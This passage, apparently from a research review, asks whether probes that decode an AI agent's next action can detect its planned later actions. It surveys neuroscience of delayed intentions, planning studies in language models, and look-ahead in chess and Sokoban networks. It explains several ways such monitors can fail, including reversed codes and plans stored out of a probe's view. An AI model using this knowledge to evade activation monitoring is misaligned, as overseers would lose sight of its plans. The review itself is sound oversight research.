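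A delayed intention also has to include information about when to act. Momennejad and Haynes (2012) studied both what people intend to do and when they intend to do it. *The effect of context and reason on the neural correlates of intentions* (Uithol, Görgen and colleagues, 2023) cites their work as evidence that separate brain regions encode the two. This agrees with what Soon and colleagues found for button presses.

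*The time between intention and action affects the experience of action* (Vinding, Jensen and Overgaard, 2015) compared immediate and delayed intentions in a behavioural experiment, without a decoder. Fifteen people watched a clock with letters appearing in the middle. In one condition, they pressed a key as soon as they felt the intention to. In the other, they noted the letter on the screen when they formed the intention and pressed when it reappeared one, three or five letters later, with a new letter each second. Afterwards, they reported when they had pressed.

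When no sound followed the press, people judged their immediate presses to be about 36 milliseconds later than they were, on average. For delayed presses, the average error ranged from 9 milliseconds too early to 1 millisecond too late, with no significant difference between the three delays. Vinding and colleagues argue that an effect of delay alone should have grown with the delay. They take the difference between immediate and delayed presses as support for two kinds of intention, which would favour Mele over Brozzo. However, a reappearing letter prompted every delayed press and none of the immediate ones. People waiting for a cue may time their actions differently, so the experiment doesn't show that the intentions differ.

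### From "now" to "later"

*Current and future goals are represented in opposite patterns in object-selective cortex* compares the two kinds of goal directly, using fMRI. In the experiment, 24 people remembered a category of object, such as cows or dressers, to look for in either the first or the second of two searches. The researchers recorded from a part of the visual system that represents object categories, and trained and tested decoders separately for current and future targets. During the first search, they could decode what people would look for in the second, but the pattern for a category as a future target was anti-correlated with the pattern for the same category as a current target.

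A decoder of current targets would therefore tend to be wrong about future ones. At a cosine of −0.5 between the probe and the plan, for example, the earlier formula gives an AUROC of 0.14. Without labelled plans to show that the sign needs reversing, a monitor would rank the most suspicious runs as the safest. The researchers propose that opposite patterns let the brain keep current and future goals apart in the same groups of neurons. An agent filling in a flight search also has to keep a planned cancellation from interfering, so a reversed code is at least worth checking for. But the participants were remembering what to look for, which is only part of an intention to act.

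*Decoding speech intent from non-frontal cortical areas* illustrates another way a held intention can look different from an immediate one. Five people waited for a signal before reading single words aloud. In the last 100 milliseconds before they spoke, a decoder could distinguish being about to speak from waiting to speak with 64% accuracy, and from silence with 68% accuracy. The difference between the two accuracies was not significant. The decoder learned to treat waiting as a negative case, even though a person who is waiting already intends to speak. As explained earlier, the usual labels train next-action probes in the same way.

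Some movement decoders do work outside the task they were trained on. *Decoding Intention at Sensorimotor Timescales* describes a model trained on repeated or imagined movements that could then decode people's intentions while they waited to make a cued movement. The wait lasted less than a second, though, and the intention concerned a single movement. Maoz also reports that brain-computer interfaces trained in one cognitive context transferred "seamlessly" to another, although the paths of neural activity and the force people used differed substantially. These recordings came from the motor cortex, where the same movement may well require similar activity whatever the reason for it.

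### The same intention in a different context

An agent's context changes a great deal during a run. By step 12, the travel program's transcript contains pages of search results that were not there at step 2. Uithol and colleagues tested whether decoders of intentions still work when the context changes, and when the reason for acting changes.

Participants saw a photograph of a breakfast or supermarket scene, with a sentence that made it sensible either to open something or to place it somewhere. For example, one sentence said that they had poured some milk and put the lid back on, so the sensible action was to put the carton away. There were two reasons for each action. Nobody told the participants which action to choose, but they gave the expected answer 93.6% of the time. Four of the 30 made too many mistakes, so the brain analysis covers the other 26.

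The scene stayed on screen for four seconds, followed by a blank screen for six. The options "open" and "place" then appeared on randomly chosen sides. Each person did 160 trials over five runs. Uithol and colleagues trained decoders on brain activity during the blank screen in four runs, using trials with one reason in one context, and tested them on the fifth. In some tests the reason and context were the same as in training. In others, one or both were new.

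| Region | Accuracy, same reason and context | Accuracy, new context | Bayes factor, new context | Bayes factor, new reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parietal | 56.0% | 51.9% | 0.74 | 180 |
| Premotor | 56.2% | 51.6% | 0.45 | 30 |
| Prefrontal | 56.2% | 51.8% | 0.67 | 25 |
| Cerebellum | 54.3% | 49.8% | 0.74 | 16 |

A Bayes factor of 30 means that the results are 30 times more likely if the decoder has some information about the action than if it has none. The decoders clearly worked for new reasons, but in a new context their accuracy was not significantly above the 50% expected from guessing. A cancellation probe that generalized in the same way would work whether the program cancels a hotel to save money or because the dates have changed, but it might fail if the program were cancelling a flight instead.

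Uithol and colleagues suggest that intentions may have no core that stays the same across contexts. If so, a context-free decoder would find nothing, however good the measurements. But the evidence for this is weak, and all four results are "anecdotal" on the researchers' own scale. A Bayes factor of 0.45 means the results are only about 2.2 times more likely if the decoder has no information than if it has some, and a factor of 0.74 means they are only about 1.4 times more likely.

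They also report an analysis of variance in which the evidence against context-free information is moderate in three regions and anecdotal in one, but their table of these results has the opposite sign in three of the four regions, so the separate tests in the table above are a safer guide. However, when both the reason and the context were new, the parietal decoder was right 53.2% of the time, with a Bayes factor of about 6 in favour of information. It is odd for a decoder to do better when more has changed, and this may be chance, but it counts against the idea that there is no information to find.

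The decoders' accuracy was also only slightly above chance to begin with. In the three cortical regions, between a quarter and a third of that margin remained in the new context, and the experiment can't show whether the remainder is real. The parts of the signal that change with context may hide a part that stays the same. The brain could also combine intention and context nonlinearly, and Uithol and colleagues note that their method would miss this.

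Another possibility is that "place" means different things in the two contexts. Putting milk away at breakfast and putting something down in a supermarket involve different objects and movements. Training on one context at a time also did nothing to stop the decoders from relying on details specific to that context. In language models, probes for truth generalized better when researchers trained them on several kinds of truth together, and decoders of intentions might too. Testing this would require at least three contexts, two for training and one for testing.

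Even a clear success would not have shown time transfer, since all the training and test data came from the same six-second delay.

### Recordings from neurons

An fMRI scanner adds up the activity of many neurons, so it can't show how individual cells represent a plan. Haynes and colleagues mention recordings from monkeys waiting to move a cursor through a maze. Cells in the lateral prefrontal cortex encoded specific moves before the monkeys made them. In related work, Saito, Mushiake and colleagues found that some cells in this area reflect the immediate goal, which is the cursor's next position, while others reflect the final goal. Both goals are therefore present before the first move. But a decoder trained on the immediate goal would rely on the first group of cells and might learn nothing about the second.

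Other work suggests that the same active neurons can represent different things over time. Elsayed and colleagues (2016) found that in the motor cortex of monkeys, the activity that prepares a movement and the activity that produces it lie along nearly orthogonal directions, which can allow the brain to prepare a movement without starting it. A decoder trained on activity during movement would therefore do little better than chance on preparatory activity, although one retrained on preparatory activity could work well.

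Xie and colleagues (2022) found a similar separation for order. When monkeys remembered a sequence of locations, prefrontal activity represented each position in the sequence in its own subspace, a separate set of directions. A decoder trained on the first item would therefore barely detect the second, as in the earlier example of a network with one direction for "cancel next" and another for "cancel in two steps".

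These findings seem to conflict with the success of the decoder trained on repeated and imagined movements, but that decoder relied on which hemisphere the movement involved. One hemisphere can be more active than the other during both preparation and movement, even if the pattern across its neurons changes completely between the two. Coarse measurements may therefore make it look easier for a decoder to transfer across time than it is at the level of single neurons. A probe reads a network's activations in fine detail, so the recordings from neurons are probably the better comparison.

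### Interfaces built around goals

A brain-computer interface decodes brain activity to control a device, such as a cursor, a robotic arm or a wheelchair. It can decode the person's next movement or their goal. Thinnes-Elker, Iljina and colleagues (2012) report in *Intention Concepts and Brain-Machine Interfacing* that many interfaces at the time used movement signals such as direction and speed. If an interface could decode the goal, the device could work out the movements itself. They add that even an interface controlled mainly by movement signals might be safer if it also decoded the goal, because a misread signal could send a wheelchair the wrong way. A monitor for AI agents could similarly combine decoders, checking the next action against a separate estimate of the plan.

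A reliable signal for goals was difficult to find. Thinnes-Elker and colleagues collected 22 imaging studies of intentions, which together reported 303 peaks of activity across the brain. Only two clusters of peaks were statistically reproducible, and both were in the supplementary motor area. One explanation they give is that researchers had treated intention as a single thing while studying different aspects of it.

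Beste, Slagter and colleagues (2026), in *Moving intentions from brains to machines*, argue that designers should build interfaces around goals and expected effects. They start from ideomotor theory, which holds that people produce voluntary actions by representing the sensory outcomes they want. Someone reaching for a light switch would, on this theory, represent the light coming on. Beste and colleagues believe that better neural recordings and AI-based decoding of sensory representations make such interfaces feasible, and that the interfaces would be more intuitive and work for more people. They propose, but do not test, decoding goals directly instead of relying on a movement decoder to detect them. The equivalent for AI agents would be to retrain the decoder on plans.

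But people can represent an outcome without intending it. "We don't want to carry out every action that we imagine," Beste told TU Dresden (2026), adding that the systems would have to learn the difference. This could be hard, since the model trained on imagined movements relied on what imagining and intending have in common to decode real intentions. Probes for agents face the same problem in distinguishing a plan to cancel from a thought about cancelling.

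### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

The longest delays in these human experiments were about 16 seconds, with at most a few other responses in between, whereas agents can work for hours. The intentions were also simple, because people only chose whether to add or subtract, or which of two buttons to press, and then did it. None of the experiments tested whether a decoder trained on single acts could distinguish a plan such as "book, then cancel" from "cancel, then book". The experiments therefore provide some evidence about time transfer but almost none about plan transfer.

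The measurements differ even more. Haynes and colleagues recorded one brain image every 2.7 seconds, and each point in it covered a 3 by 3 by 1.5 millimetre block of tissue. These limits partly explain the accuracies of 56% and 71%, so those figures don't predict how well a probe would do on an agent. A decoder may fail on a brain because the scanner missed the signal. Researchers can rule out this explanation in a network because they can record every activation at every token, but they still have to find the right layer, position and labels.

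Researchers can restart the travel program from the same transcript a hundred times and count how often it cancels. Soon and colleagues could not return a person to their state seven seconds before a decision to see whether they would choose the same button again. If a probe at step 2 predicts the cancellation with 58% accuracy, reruns of the program can show whether it was already almost certain to cancel in a few trips or only slightly inclined to cancel in all of them. Researchers can also alter the program's activations and see what it does, as they did with the Othello model.

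Brains are a doubtful guide even to what a probe should look for. A person has to keep an intention in the brain during the delay unless they write it down, whereas a language model can work out the plan again from the transcript. The patterns that stop a person from acting too soon, such as orthogonal preparation or reversed codes for future goals, may therefore have no counterpart in the model. But training might have produced something similar, because the model also has to avoid writing a planned tool call too early. The brain experiments can't determine which is true.

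AI researchers can borrow the experimental designs more easily than the results. Maoz mentions tracking intentions in advanced AI systems as one use of this research, and the experiment by Uithol and colleagues would adapt well. Researchers could train a probe on activations from just before the travel program cancels a hotel to save money. They could then change one thing at a time, testing the probe on hotels cancelled for another reason, on flights cancelled to save money, and at an earlier step before the original kind of cancellation.

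The earlier step is the hardest to test fairly, because the transcript is shorter and lacks the later search results. To match the context, researchers could insert the same museum pages and flight results before the user's request in some trips, and ask the program to cancel only after one more task. If the probe then works at the earlier step, it probably failed in ordinary runs because the context was different. If it still fails, the program may represent a cancellation planned for later differently from one that is due now.

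## Evidence from text generation: how far ahead a language model settles its words

A language model writes one token at a time, so researchers can use it to compare near and distant actions without building an agent. The next word stands in for an agent's next action, and later words for actions the agent may already have planned. The model also has a built-in decoder for the next action, because its final step turns the last vector into a probability for every possible next token.

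### Later words in a single activation

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether a single token's activation contains information about more than the next word. They used GPT-J-6B, which has 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). At some layers, they could predict what the model would write after the next token with more than 48% accuracy.

This could happen for two reasons, which Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call pre-caching and breadcrumbs in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help with the next token but will help later. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and that information also happens to help later.

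Ordinary training can produce pre-caching. When a model predicts a word badly, training adjusts the computation at that word and the earlier computations that fed into it. Wu and colleagues compared ordinary models with models trained without the second adjustment, which they call myopic training. In one artificial task, the model received a random number at each position and usually had to repeat it. Occasionally, it instead had to apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten numbers and add up the results, which was hard to do all at once. Even when only 1% of positions required this sum, so that any given number had about a 10% chance of ever being needed, the ordinary model learned to compute the function as each number arrived. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero.

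Transformers can therefore learn to prepare for later tokens, but it is less clear how much they do so in ordinary language. Wu and colleagues found little pre-caching in small language models such as GPT-2. Pre-caching increased with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports a test on Gemma 2 that used linear maps trained to predict words up to five tokens ahead. The maps relied less on pre-cached features than on features that directly serve the next token, which the researchers consider strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

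A decoder trained to predict the next word learns to use whatever features help predict it. If those features also contain information about later words, the decoder may respond to the later words too. But a feature that the model computes only for later words doesn't help predict the next one, so training doesn't teach the decoder to use it. A decoder trained on an agent's next action is therefore most likely to miss information that the model has prepared only for later use.

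### A rhyme chosen before the line

Most sentences can end in many ways, so a model may form few detectable plans when it writes ordinary text. In a rhyming couplet, though, the first line determines the sound that the second should end on, and the model has to write several words before it reaches the rhyme.

The couplet that Williams discusses comes from a 2025 experiment by Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, six tokens before the rhyme, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also injected a feature for "green", which made the model use that word even though it doesn't rhyme.

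Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words before it, from "like a starving", which leads naturally to "rabbit", to "a powerful", which leads to "habit". The planned word had therefore influenced the words leading up to it. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, reports that Anthropic's researchers got the injected word into the line in 70% of 25 poems. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated.

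Other researchers couldn't repeat the experiment on the same model, because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights. Several groups have since run similar experiments on open models, and they disagree about how common planning is.

### Probes and patches at the line break

*Where's the Plan?* covers 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. As a control, the researchers first trained probes on ordinary text, a separate one for each layer and distance ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

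The researchers then trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word, which came on average eight tokens after the line break. Probes at the line break did far better than probes at the same distance in ordinary text, and far better than probes inside the second line, even though these were closer to the rhyme. In the Gemma family, their advantage over probes at the first token of the second line grew with model size, from 11 percentage points in the smallest to 38 in the largest.

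*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) traces how the larger Qwen3 models write couplets, and offers a likely explanation for why a probe works better further from the act. These models produce most of the second line with little planning. Towards the end, features that signal the approaching end of the line direct attention back to the first line, which brings the rhyming sound forward. A probe on the current token in the middle of the line may therefore have little to detect, although the sound is still stored a few tokens back.

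The researchers tested whether the models use the information at the line break by patching, which means replacing activations from one run with those from another. For example, they ran a model on a first line ending in "fright" but swapped in activations from a version ending in "fear". If the model then wrote "and hoped that someone would appear", the patched position had determined the rhyme. Patching all layers at the line break produced the new rhyme 67% of the time in Gemma 3 27B, but at most 7% of the time in the other 13 models. When the researchers instead patched the last word of the first line, the new rhyme appeared 76% of the time in the largest Qwen3 model and 75% in the largest Llama model.

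So the probes detected the rhyme at the line break in several models that barely used it there. The patching results come from only five pairs of first lines, with 20 samples each, but the difference between Gemma 3 27B and the rest is too large for this to matter much.

### Steering rhymes and answers

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, concluded much more generally that implicit planning is present in all 23 models they tested, which have 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over first lines ending in one sound, did the same for another sound, and took the difference. They then added 1.5 times this difference to the activations at a single token at the end of a new first line. Except in the models that rhymed worst, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the models normally rhyme.

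Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To measure how well the earlier words in such lines set up the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. Although the text no longer included the word to rhyme with, the model still chose a word with the right sound more often than chance.

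They also steered answers to questions. In English, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word, so a model that is going to answer "an eye" must account for "eye" one word early. Steering from "eye" towards "heart" made "a" more common and "an" less common. Pairs of this kind gave the same pattern in all 23 models.

A test on Gemma 3 27B helps to rule out the possibility that steering affects only the verb before the number. The model was asked how many keys are left if there were seven and four were lost, and the answer began with "Now there". Steering towards "1" made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. Adding "is" to the prompt without steering never made it write "1", so the steering must have carried information about the number as well as the verb.

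### Why the studies disagree

*Where's the Plan?* and Maar and colleagues got similar results with couplets. Interventions on the last word of the first line worked in most or all models, while interventions at the line break worked only in Gemma 3 27B in the first study, and in that model and Gemma 2 9B in the second. But the two studies interpret the last-word result differently. *Where's the Plan?* treats it as the model relying on the first line, because making the activation of "fright" resemble that of "fear" may simply make the model rhyme with a different word, as if researchers had edited the first line. Maar and colleagues count it as planning because the words leading up to the rhyme also change.

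The disagreement is partly about whether a plan has to be stored. A model could go back to the first line at each word and favour words that lead towards the right sound, without storing a chosen rhyme. The travel program might similarly work out its cancellation afresh at each step.

Hanna and Ameisen define planning almost exactly as Maar and colleagues do. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word and also shape the words before it. Yet they found little of the second effect in couplets. When they steered Qwen3 towards a new rhyme, the larger models used it about 40% of the time. They then removed the last word from the steered and original lines, and found hardly any difference in how easily the model, still under steering, could produce the new rhyme after each.

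Their test is harder to pass than Maar and colleagues' test. In their test, the model could still see the first line and was being pushed towards the new rhyme, so it might have forced that rhyme onto almost any line. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line, which left the model with only the words of the second and made a small influence easier to detect. The two results are compatible if models prepare for their rhymes only slightly.

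The studies also differ on "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen gave models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Qwen3 14B wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and silencing such planned-word features made "an" less likely. Hanna and Ameisen also found the beginnings of this mechanism in the 4B and 8B models, where amplifying the planned-word features made "an" more likely. Maar and colleagues instead measured whether steering changes how often a model writes "an", which can happen even in a model that often gets the article wrong. They had also removed questions that small models tended to answer incorrectly.

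Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, set stricter criteria. They count a feature as planning only if it corresponds to a later word and suppressing it has three effects: the next token changes, at least one token between that one and the later word changes, and the later word no longer appears. Gemma 2 2B completed Anthropic's carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature met the criteria. Features for "habit" affected the output only when the model reached that word, which the researchers call improvisation.

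The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort pairs of values by their second element, which has index "1" because indexing starts at 0. A feature for "1" was already active when the model wrote "sorted", and suppressing it made the model close the bracket early and fail the task. Gemma 2 2B switched between planning and improvising even from one token to the next.

Jacopin's results for Gemma 2 2B also suggest that it settles rhymes late. In one poem, the prompt ended with "And found a hidden passage", and the next word had to rhyme with "about". Jacopin suppressed the features for that sound and injected one for "around". At the last position of the prompt, this raised the probability of "around" from almost zero to 46%, but at the 30 earlier positions it had no noticeable effect. Intervening at the line break made no difference in further tests either. Since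 the rhyme was the next word, this is evidence about the model's next action. Six other methods, including a form of steering similar to the one that worked for Maar and colleagues, failed to redirect the model's rhymes, so the choice of prompt and position may matter a great deal.

| Study | Test in couplets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Where's the Plan?* | Patching the line break changes the rhyme | 1 of 14 models |
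| Maar and colleagues | Steering the end of the first line changes the rhyme and the words before it | All 23 models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Steering changes the rhyme and makes the line fit it better | Larger models change the rhyme, but the line fits hardly any better |
| Nainani and colleagues | Suppressing features changes the next word and removes the rhyme | No planning in Gemma 2 2B |
| Jacopin | Injecting a feature at one position changes the rhyme | Only just before the rhyme, in two small models |

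These are small models by current standards, and most of the measures rise with size, so larger models may well plan further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the type of training also matters. In ordinary training on text, a model that predicts "a" where it needed "an" is given the correct word before it continues, so poor planning doesn't harm its later predictions. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output removes this correction, which should increase the pressure to plan. Even so, a rhyme is only about eight tokens away, and an agent's plan has to last far longer.

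### A word that the probe predicts but the model hasn't planned

A model can write 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on without a plan, yet a probe could easily predict the number it will write ten places later. Hanna and Ameisen use this example to argue that decoding a later word is not enough to show planning, and then test a more realistic case.

In one experiment, researchers gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. A small nonlinear probe used the last token of the prompt to predict which of four common animals the model would name. For Llama 3 8B, the probe's F1 score was 0.6 to 0.7. F1 accounts for both misses and false alarms, and a perfect probe scores 1. An earlier study had interpreted similar results as evidence of planning.

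Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the model had been relying on the information there, it should have switched to the other animal. Every model switched in fewer than 10% of cases, and the animal usually stayed the same.

In one story, the model wrote that "a small, curious fox darted into the garage". The words "small" and "curious" would suit a cat or a mouse just as well, so they show no sign of the fox's influence. The probe may have detected features of the story that make a fox likely, which the model could use again when it reached the noun. Or the plan may have been spread over several tokens, so that replacing one was not enough.

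Even when a later word influences earlier ones, the model may not have settled on it, as Williams argues about "rabbit" and "habit". Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that models keep information about correct continuations that they don't end up using. How much they keep depends on how hard the task is and how good the model is.

### Did one probe work at two distances?

Nearly all the probe results in this section come from retrained probes. *Where's the Plan?* trains a new probe for each distance in ordinary text and for each position in a couplet. None of these studies trains a probe just before the rhyming word and applies it unchanged at the line break, although this would be a direct and fairly easy test of time transfer.

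The closest result concerns a single feature that Maar and colleagues found in Gemma 2 9B with a sparse autoencoder. The feature responds to words that rhyme with "night", and it also tends to respond at the line break after a first line with that rhyme, before the model has written the second line. It isn't just reacting to the previous word, because in a sample of 100 couplets it was consistently inactive at the line break after the second line, which also follows a word ending in "-ight". The researchers also steered the model at the line break with this feature and one for words that rhyme with "deep". In one poem, this changed the rhyme from "-eep" to "-ight" in 832 of 1,000 runs.

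A shared feature of this kind would allow time transfer to succeed. But this feature also responds to "-ight" words that the model is only reading, so a monitor based on it would confuse mentioning a word with planning to use it. The planned rhyme also has the same sound as the end of the first line, so researchers would need to look at couplets where the model fails to rhyme to tell which of the two the feature represents. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to "-ight" words but not at the line break, so time transfer may work in one model and fail in another.

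Nainani and colleagues used something close to a frozen next-action decoder. To find features that point to later words, they applied the model's final step, which normally produces the probabilities for the next token, to features at earlier positions. In the sorting task, this method ranked "1" first for a feature at the word "sorted", 11 tokens before the model wrote "1". However, the researchers already had the finished code and searched circuits of 20,000 to 30,000 features for any that pointed to a word in it. Some features will do so by chance. A monitor would have to identify the right feature before the code is written.

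Other evidence also suggests that the last layer is a poor place to look for plans. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) cites several studies in which probes predicted later words best from early and middle layers, while accuracy on the next word peaked at the last layer. A researcher who picks the layer that best predicts the next action could therefore lose much of the information about the plan.

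### Plans that change as the text grows

A probe can read a model's plan correctly and still make a wrong prediction, because the plan may change. Yan and colleagues suggest that plans change because models are less certain how to continue text written by people than text they have written themselves. At first, models rely heavily on general expectations from training. As they write more, they become more certain and move towards a plan that fits the request better.

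To test this, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to guess the heights of 60 random British adults in a row. They collected 69 lists from each model and fitted a separate regression for each distance ahead. The predictions got much worse with distance. At eight tokens, or three guesses ahead, the predictions improved as the list went on, eventually explaining nearly 80% of the variation for Llama and close to 100% for Qwen.

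Yan and colleagues interpret this as a plan that shifts early and then settles. But the software always picked the most probable token, which tends to make long lists repetitive, and a repetitive list is easy to predict even if the model has no plan. Fitting a regression to 69 lists with several thousand activations each can also make the predictions look more accurate than they are.

In a second experiment, the models saw 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and had to continue the list. When the curve's mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9, and its later numbers moved towards the correct mean. The researchers then started a new list with 64 numbers that Llama had generated itself, and its first number averaged 9.4. This result supports their explanation, but they would need to decode the model's activations to show that an internal plan had changed as well as the output.

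If agents behave similarly, a decoder may correctly detect an early plan that the agent later abandons. The travel program could intend at step 2 to cancel the hotel, then decide at step 6, based on its own notes, to keep it. This is another reason not to label plans by their outcome. Low accuracy many steps ahead can therefore mean that the decoder fails to detect early plans or that the agent often abandons them. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could compare the decoder's accuracy on all runs with its accuracy on runs where the program's written reasoning keeps the same plan from step 2 to step 12. If accuracy is much higher on the second group, changes of plan probably caused many of the errors.

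## Evidence from worlds where the right plan is known: chess, Sokoban and grid navigation

A couplet can end in many acceptable ways, so researchers can't say in advance which word a model should have planned. Games and mazes mostly avoid this problem. A chess puzzle has a known solution several moves long, and a simple program can compute the shortest route through a maze. The agent also has only a few possible actions at each step, so researchers can list the upcoming actions and compare them with a probe's predictions.

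The list can come from the best plan or from what the agent went on to do. The two differ when the agent makes mistakes, and King and Dehaene advised checking that a decoder fails where its subject fails. The chess studies below use the best plan but mostly keep to puzzles that the network solves, so they include few mistakes to check. The Sokoban and maze studies use the agent's own later moves.

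### Moves ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program. The full program searches through possible continuations, but the researchers used the network without the search. On its own, the network processes a position once and gives a probability for every legal move, so any look-ahead must happen within its 15 layers. It still plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. The network is a transformer with one vector for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model has one for each token.

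The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles. They dropped those that a weaker version of the network could solve and those that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500. Each has a single winning line of at least three moves, beginning with Leela's move, the opponent's reply, and Leela's next move.

To test whether Leela uses the third move when choosing the first, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered the best move. They then patched activations from the changed board into a run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the square where the first move lands, lowered them by only 0.55 on average.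 The network was evidently using information stored on the third move's square to choose its first move.

They also trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. Given the first move, the probe scores each square by comparing that square's vector with the vector on the first move's landing square. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for probes trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

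Looking ahead should help most in these puzzles, so the 92% figure may not hold in ordinary positions. A network can also represent a good future move and then play something else. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analysis on "forgotten" puzzles, where Leela doesn't end up playing the solution, and argues that habits learned in training can override the look-ahead. A probe might then decode the winning line correctly but still mispredict the move Leela plays.

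*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to the fifth and seventh moves. The probes were less accurate for more distant moves, and for the seventh move they were poor, though still better than probes on a random network. Their accuracy on later moves also dropped sharply at the last layer, probably because the output depends only on the next move. Several studies of text generation found the same pattern.

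Leela uses some of the same components for near and far moves. One attention component carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square, and Cruz found that it probably does the same for the fifth move in longer puzzles. It seemed to respond to the pattern of squares, such as the opponent capturing on the square Leela had just moved to, rather than to how far ahead the pattern occurred. That should make time transfer easier, but neither study tested a probe trained on one move on a different move.

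Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which Leela was about equally likely to choose either of two lines. Corrupting the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other. The network therefore represents moves from lines it doesn't go on to play. A monitor that reads future moves would need to distinguish the chosen plan from rejected ones.

### A plan laid out on the Sokoban board

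In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled room. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level impossible, and it helps to plan ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, without being given a model of its rules. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the 8 by 8 board and carries them over to the next step. This gives the agent a lasting hidden memory that a standard language model lacks.

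The researchers labelled each square with the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never" if it wouldn't push one off again. They got these labels by letting the agent finish the level and working backwards. A second set of labels recorded the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square. Their simplest probe takes only the 32 numbers for one square as input. It has 160 weights, 32 for each of the five possible labels, and uses the same weights on every square.

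Probes on the second layer predicted box pushes with F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions. Probes that saw only what was on the square scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. Probes for the agent's own steps scored slightly lower than those for box pushes, at 0.82 to 0.83 in the same layer. The probes' predictions, drawn on the board as arrows, form trails that usually lead from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the probes' scores rose during the wait, which suggests that the agent used the extra time to improve its plan.

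They then changed the agent's plan. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. At every step they added the probe's "never" direction to the stored numbers for squares on the short route. They also added the direction that would start the agent on the long route, until it took that step. Depending on the layer, the agent completed the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, compared with 28% to 34% when they added random vectors of similar size. Rerouting a box was harder and worked in 56%, 73% and 81% of cases in the three layers, compared with 32%, 31% and 4% for random vectors.

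These interventions changed what the agent did over a whole level, which is much stronger evidence than a good probe score. But they also pushed the agent towards a particular early step, so they don't isolate the later part of the plan.

### Why one probe can read near and far moves

The same 160-weight decoder can detect both a push that is due now and one that is due twenty steps later, because the agent stores each push on the square where it will happen. The timing of a push affects which square the researcher has to check, but the test is the same for every square.

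A next-action probe on a language model usually reads only the current token, so it can predict only one action, such as the travel program's flight search. In Sokoban, the next push and a later push are usually on different squares, so a probe can predict both correctly at once.

A code that stores a plan by location shows the order of actions only indirectly. A researcher can follow the arrows from a box to its target, but if two boxes have separate paths, the arrows don't show which one the agent will push first.

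Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan by time step. They trained probes to predict the agent's action at each number of steps ahead, from one to ten. Each probe read all of a layer's activations and had 64 times as many weights as a single-square probe, but these probes did only slightly better than probes that saw just the board. A researcher who had used only these probes might have concluded that the agent hardly plans at all. Retraining a decoder on later actions can therefore miss a plan if the network doesn't organize it by time step.

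For an agent that works with software, the closest equivalent of a Sokoban square may be an object such as a booking, a file or an account. Researchers could train a probe on the tokens that name each booking to predict whether the agent will cancel it, change it or leave it alone. But the Sokoban agent updates its activations for every square at each step, whereas a language model's vectors for earlier tokens stay fixed. The probe would therefore have to read a mention of the booking that comes after the agent adopts its plan.

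### Channels for the next move alone

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later examined a separately trained Sokoban network of the same design in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel holds one number per square. They identified 59 "path channels" that store parts of the route, and eight channels that represent only the agent's next action.

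Short-term path channels predict moves well up to about ten steps ahead, while long-term path channels predict moves beyond that, until the end of the level. The network needs both kinds when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel holds the later push while a short-term channel holds the earlier one, and once the first box has passed, the later push moves into a short-term channel. Directions compete only in the short-term channels, so a stored push doesn't interfere with the current one. The agent therefore indexes its plan by place, but also keeps near and far moves partly separate.

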